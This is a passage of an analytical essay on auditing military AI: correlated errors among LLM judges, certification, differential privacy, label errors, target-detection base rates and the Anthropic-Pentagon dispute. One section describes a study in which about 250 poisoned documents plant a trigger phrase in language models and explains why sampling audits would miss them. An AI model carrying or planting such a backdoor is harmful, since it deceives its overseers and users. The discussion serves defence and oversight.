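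The problem remains in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. On one test, three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Hossain and colleagues also estimated how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the estimate is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). The average correlation for six leading models was 0.44, so the panel was equivalent to 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44), or about 1.9 independent judges. In the example where 5% of faults escape, the correlation between Ann's and Bob's errors is also almost exactly 0.44, so that example is realistic for today's best models, at least on this kind of task.

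Adding five weaker models that anyone can download doubled the panel's worth to 3.8 independent judges. It also raised the accuracy of the panel's majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5% on the same test and from 67.3% to 71.3% on a second test, about safety. But the most independent panel wasn't always the most accurate. On the first test, the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored 93.3% by themselves. A developer choosing checkers therefore has to weigh their accuracy against their independence, and the best mix depends on the task.

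How the checkers combine their answers also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a legal test on which a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A safety check could instead send a case to a person whenever any model objects. It would then miss only the cases in which every model agreed on the wrong answer, which could be at most 1.6% of the questions on this test. The two-person rule works similarly, because each person can stop the other. Sending every objection to a person would raise many false alarms, though, and people who see too many may stop paying attention.

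A checker bought from a different company may still make the same errors as the system it checks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses using AI to write, defend and test software, describes different vendor labels as weak evidence of independence, because companies train on overlapping public data and test against the same benchmarks. It cites a study in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. Developers would have to measure how much the errors overlap, and do so again after every update.

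Even an independent checker can only compare a system with the specification it receives. A checking AI given Boeing's specification for MCAS, which assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, might have confirmed that the software did what its designers intended, but someone would still have had to question whether that assumption was realistic.

### Certification and trade secrets

Outside reviewers can question a developer's assumptions only if they know what those assumptions are, and companies don't want to reveal how their algorithms and data sets work. Carter sees government certification as a way around this, because government already handles the secrets of competing companies when it regulates them or buys from them. He thinks secrecy between companies is a much bigger barrier to sharing knowledge about AI than government classification, because most of the innovation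 now happens inside companies.

Carter's solution is sensible, but the 737 MAX shows that a certifier needs more than a promise of confidentiality. The FAA was entitled to examine the aircraft but never learned of the test pilot's slow response. Developers should have to hand over unfavorable test results without being asked, and the certifier needs enough experts of its own to understand them.

Congress has moved partway toward such a system for the Pentagon. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models. It must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles, with the level of scrutiny depending on the risk of the intended use. The framework is due by June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems, by which time developers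 will have released many new models.

The act sets no minimum level of performance. It also defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department, so a targeting tool used by a few dozen officers might not need an assessment. If that tool only recommended targets, it would also fall outside the directive's senior review. The Pentagon will assess itself. The chief digital and AI officer, who leads the work, must also set up test environments that Congress wants partly to speed up adoption.

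The Pentagon's operational test office is a more independent checker. But in May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to about half that. The further budget cut requested this year would leave the office with even fewer resources just as it has more to test because of AI.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors to monitor the safety of their models by December 31, 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by then.

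AI labs' pledges to hire auditors are closer to Carter's idea of qualified review than anything that existed when he wrote, but they aren't government certification. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company will hire its own auditor, which may make the auditor reluctant to deliver bad news. And an auditor who examines a company's general-purpose model won't necessarily see the targeting system a military contractor builds with it.

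## Checking the data and judging the use

A well-tested algorithm can still go wrong if its data are bad, so Carter wants an ethical audit of the data too. The auditors would examine the data used to train the system, the data it processes in use, and how well the two match. He accepts the rule of "garbage in, garbage out", but says a program running on bad data may still produce a useful hint. An analyst could follow up a hint that a warehouse has unusual traffic, but the hint would not justify bombing the warehouse.

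### Where the data came from

The audit begins with where the data came from. For Carter, the trickiest data is "unstructured", meaning large jumbles collected incidentally. He considers some data sets morally questionable from the start, such as those the Chinese government collects to control its population.

Carter rejects consent as an excuse for abusing data, but he leaves it some role, because he objects only to consent "without expert guardrails". He doesn't describe the guardrails. One might be an ethics board, like those that review medical experiments, to decide whether a use is acceptable before anyone asks people to consent. Consent is little help with military data, because an army can't ask the people it watches by drone for permission.

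Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. Carter warns that the risk of identification rises "in surprising ways" when someone combines two anonymous databases. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed a version of this in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008). Netflix had published the film ratings of about 500,000 subscribers, without names, for a competition to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov compared these ratings with a few dozen public profiles on the film site IMDb and identified two subscribers' records with near certainty. They calculated that eight ratings, with dates accurate to within two weeks, would single out 99% of the subscribers, even if two of the ratings were wrong.

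### Differential privacy

Carter recommends differential privacy as a more durable protection and describes it as mixing fake data with true data in a quantified way. More exactly, it usually adds random noise to results calculated from the data, in an amount calibrated to hide any one person's contribution.

Suppose a health agency wants to publish the number of people in a town who have a certain disease. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most one. The agency draws a random number from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, and adds it to the true count. The distribution's scale is 1/ε, so a smaller ε (epsilon) means more noise and more privacy. The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε, which is about 1.4 when ε = 1 and about 14 when ε = 0.1.

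The guarantee compares any two databases, *D* and *D′*, that differ by one person. For any set of possible results *S*, the publishing method *M* must satisfy:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

When ε = 0.1, no result is more than about 1.11 times as likely with a given person in the database as without them, so the result reveals very little about whether they are in it. When ε = 1, the limit is about 2.7 times. Unlike the protection from removing names, this guarantee holds whatever other databases an attacker has.

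But repeated questions weaken this protection. If the agency answers the same question 100 times, adding fresh noise at ε = 1 each time, an attacker can average the answers and usually get within a fraction of a person of the true count. The total ε is then 100, so the agency has to set a limit on the total and stop answering when it reaches that limit.

Noise also distorts figures about small groups the most. Noise with a standard deviation of 14 hardly matters to a count of 100,000, but it could easily turn a count of 20 into 6 or 34. Auditors checking whether a data set covers a small minority may therefore have to use the least reliable numbers.

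The US Census Bureau had a similar problem when it used differential privacy for the 2020 census. In *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) examined the bureau's trial data and found that the method systematically undercounted people in racially and politically mixed precincts. They also said the data were not accurate enough for drawing electoral districts of equal population.

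The bureau reduced the noise before it released the final redistricting data, which had a total ε of about 19.6. At that level, e<sup>ε</sup> is more than 300 million, so the formal guarantee for the whole release is very weak, although each table used only part of the total. An auditor who hears that a data set "uses differential privacy" should ask for the value of ε.

### Gaps, old records and labels

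For the rest of the audit, Carter sees "no substitute for a qualitative examination with a skeptical eye." He wants auditors to define the full range of cases the data should cover and check for gaps, especially in parts of that range that represent a minority.

High average accuracy can hide such a gap. If a system is about 99% accurate for most people but only 60% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the population, its overall accuracy is still 98.6%. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru found such gaps when they tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

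Carter accepts an "understood absence" of data, so he doesn't ask anyone to fill every gap. A program trained only on desert images may be fine for a desert campaign, but somebody then has to keep commanders from using it in a city.

The auditors should also look for outdated entries, which were reportedly the fault in the Minab school strike. Carter describes the audit as a check to make before deployment, which isn't enough for a list of targets. A record that is right on the day of the audit can be wrong a year later because a building has changed hands. Every record needs a date, and someone should check the record again before any attack.

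Labels are another source of error. Carter points out that most data sets depend on a human tagger who decided, for example, whether a picture showed a dog or a cat. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong.

Military images can be much harder to label. A picture of a man with a rifle may not show whether he is a fighter, a guard or a farmer, and taggers on the same team may all make the same guess. Auditors should ask what evidence the taggers had and how often they disagreed.

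### Data that an enemy has corrupted

An enemy might also plant bad data on purpose. Carter recommends auditing data through documentation, multiple qualified checkers, simulations and sampling, but sampling is a weak defense against this threat. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of four sizes on data that included planted documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to make any of the models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

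The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens, or fragments of text. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, that is about 260 million documents. Auditors who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one of the 250. Software could scan every document, but someone would have to specify what to look for. People testing the finished model would probably miss the fault unless they happened to use the trigger.

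The experiment supports Carter's decision to start with the origin of the data, because controlling who can add documents is easier than finding 250 bad ones later. It doesn't show that an enemy could plant more dangerous behavior as easily as gibberish.

### Which uses need the most care

Carter doesn't think every application needs this much scrutiny. He ranks them roughly as follows:

- Entertainment and advertising can tolerate many errors.
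- Commerce and some parts of finance fall in between, because their errors mostly cost money and companies can allow for them in their prices.
- National security needs much more scrutiny, above all the use of force. So do law enforcement, health care, autonomous vehicles, decisions about credit, housing and employment, and some parts of elections and politics.

Carter adds that even a harmless-looking consumer product can "turn in dark directions" if its real purpose is to deceive people, manipulate them, or invade their privacy.

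It is better to judge uses by how much harm an error could do and whether anyone could undo it than by industry, which is only a rough guide. An army program that orders spare boots needs less care than an online shop's program that tells customers how much medicine to take.

Carter explains the difference with two kinds of error. A Type I error is a false alarm, such as showing an advertisement to someone who won't buy the product. A Type II error is a miss, such as failing to show it to someone who would. An advertiser can tolerate many errors of both kinds.

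Suppose a military detector examines 1,000 objects, of which 10 are real targets. It finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. On average it flags 9.5 real targets and 49.5 other objects, so only about 16% of its alarms are correct. An advertiser would be delighted if 16% of the people who saw an advertisement bought the product, but an air force that attacked everything the detector flagged would hit about five wrong objects for every real target.

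The same detector could look excellent in testing if targets were more common there than in use. If half of the 1,000 test objects were targets, it would flag 475 of them and 25 other objects, so 95% of its alarms would be correct. This is one reason auditors need to compare the test data with the conditions of use.

Requiring a second sensor to agree would reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, the pair would flag about 9 real targets and 2.5 other objects. Nearly 80% of the alarms would then be correct, but the pair would miss about one target in ten instead of one in twenty. Whether that is better depends on the job. A ship's crew under missile attack may prefer one sensor, with its extra false alarms, because a single miss could sink the ship.

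Writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro argues that armed forces should set this balance in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van in a combat zone where most white vans are harmless. An operator who is under stress and knows no more than the system does is unlikely to correct its decision reliably. Santoro would rather have operators watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a change in its pattern of attacks.

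I think Carter is right that people should choose the acceptable error rates before the fighting starts. But operators sometimes know more than the system. If someone has just radioed that a targeted van is carrying wounded civilians, the operator should be able to stop the attack.

### Who decides which uses are allowed?

Someone must also decide whether to permit a use at all. Carter says that applying AI to "inherently immoral purposes" is indefensible, but he doesn't say who should identify those purposes. He expected government and companies to work closely. In his account, America's move from farms to factories succeeded because the government provided public education, labor protections and safety standards for food and drugs, which helped people trust the new industries. As Secretary of Defense, he opened Pentagon offices in technology hubs and founded a service to bring young technologists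 into the department. He doesn't discuss what should happen if a company and the Pentagon disagree about a use.

Anthropic and the Pentagon had such a disagreement in 2026. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the terms of use for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

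Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons the day before the Pentagon's deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that today's frontier AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve the systems' reliability. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

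The Pentagon's main objection was that a supplier should not control military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. An under secretary also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* defends the government's position, arguing that officials accountable to the American people should set the terms of war, rather than profit-seeking companies.

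On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that excludes it from sensitive military systems, and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. He relied on two different laws for the designation, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts, with opposite results:

- In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found it undisputed that the company couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.
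- In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim. It accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court appears not to have decided by early December. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

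Carter expected customers to demand ethical safeguards from reluctant engineers. In this case Anthropic, the supplier, insisted on limits that the Pentagon, its customer, refused. Anthropic's position on weapons is easy to defend by Carter's standard, because a company that sold a model for a job it believed the model couldn't do reliably would have trouble arguing after a disaster that it had been diligent. But the Pentagon can test reliability for itself, and the reliability objection should disappear if the models become good enough.

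Better models would strengthen the objection to mass surveillance. That objection concerns what a government may do to its citizens, and elected lawmakers have a better claim to settle that question than a company or the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted in April that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models. Until it does, allowing "all lawful uses" leaves many of these decisions to the Pentagon.

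### Would restraint give China an advantage?

Hegseth's case for removing limits rests partly on competition. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes him calling military AI "a race for the foreseeable future". Carter also wanted the United States to win that race, and he doubted China would respect the same moral scruples. But he argued the United States would not be at a disadvantage, because good engineering can deliver both high performance and good ethics.

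He also rejected the common argument that China will lead in AI because its larger population gives it more data. Carter knew of no AI that was qualitatively better because it had three times as much data. China's population is more than four times that of the United States, but this makes little difference to his point. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is proportional to *D*<sup>−0.095</sup> when the amount of training data, *D*, is the limiting factor. Three times as much data would reduce the loss by about 10%, and four times as much by about 12%.

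That improvement is real but not decisive. A country's population is also a poor measure of how much useful military data it has, since a billion people's phone use doesn't produce data such as sonar recordings of American submarines.

Carter thinks the more important difference is how intrusively China collects and uses data, and he expects it to excel at "the AI of totalitarianism". A country that refuses to monitor everyone will be worse at mass surveillance, but Carter doesn't consider that a loss.

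His claim is harder to assess for weapons. Ethics and performance often go together, because attacking 49.5 wrong objects wastes bombs as well as lives. In the detector example, a second sensor removes 95% of the false alarms and misses only about 5% of the targets the first one found. But if the second check takes ten minutes, a mobile missile launcher may drive away in that time. Better engineering can shorten the delay but may not eliminate it, and an opponent that doesn't care about false alarms can fire at once.

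Testing also costs money and delays new systems, and an opponent that skips it may field a newer model first. Carter doesn't estimate the expense or the delay. He could reply that a rushed weapon may fail in battle, but that only justifies testing for such failures, not waiting another six months to reduce harm to civilians when the weapon already works well enough to win.

The Pentagon now has a way to act on the argument for speed. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, except those set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, so if that description is accurate, the board might be able to waive parts of it. Congress could prevent this by writing the directive's review process into law, as the Senate committee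 has proposed.
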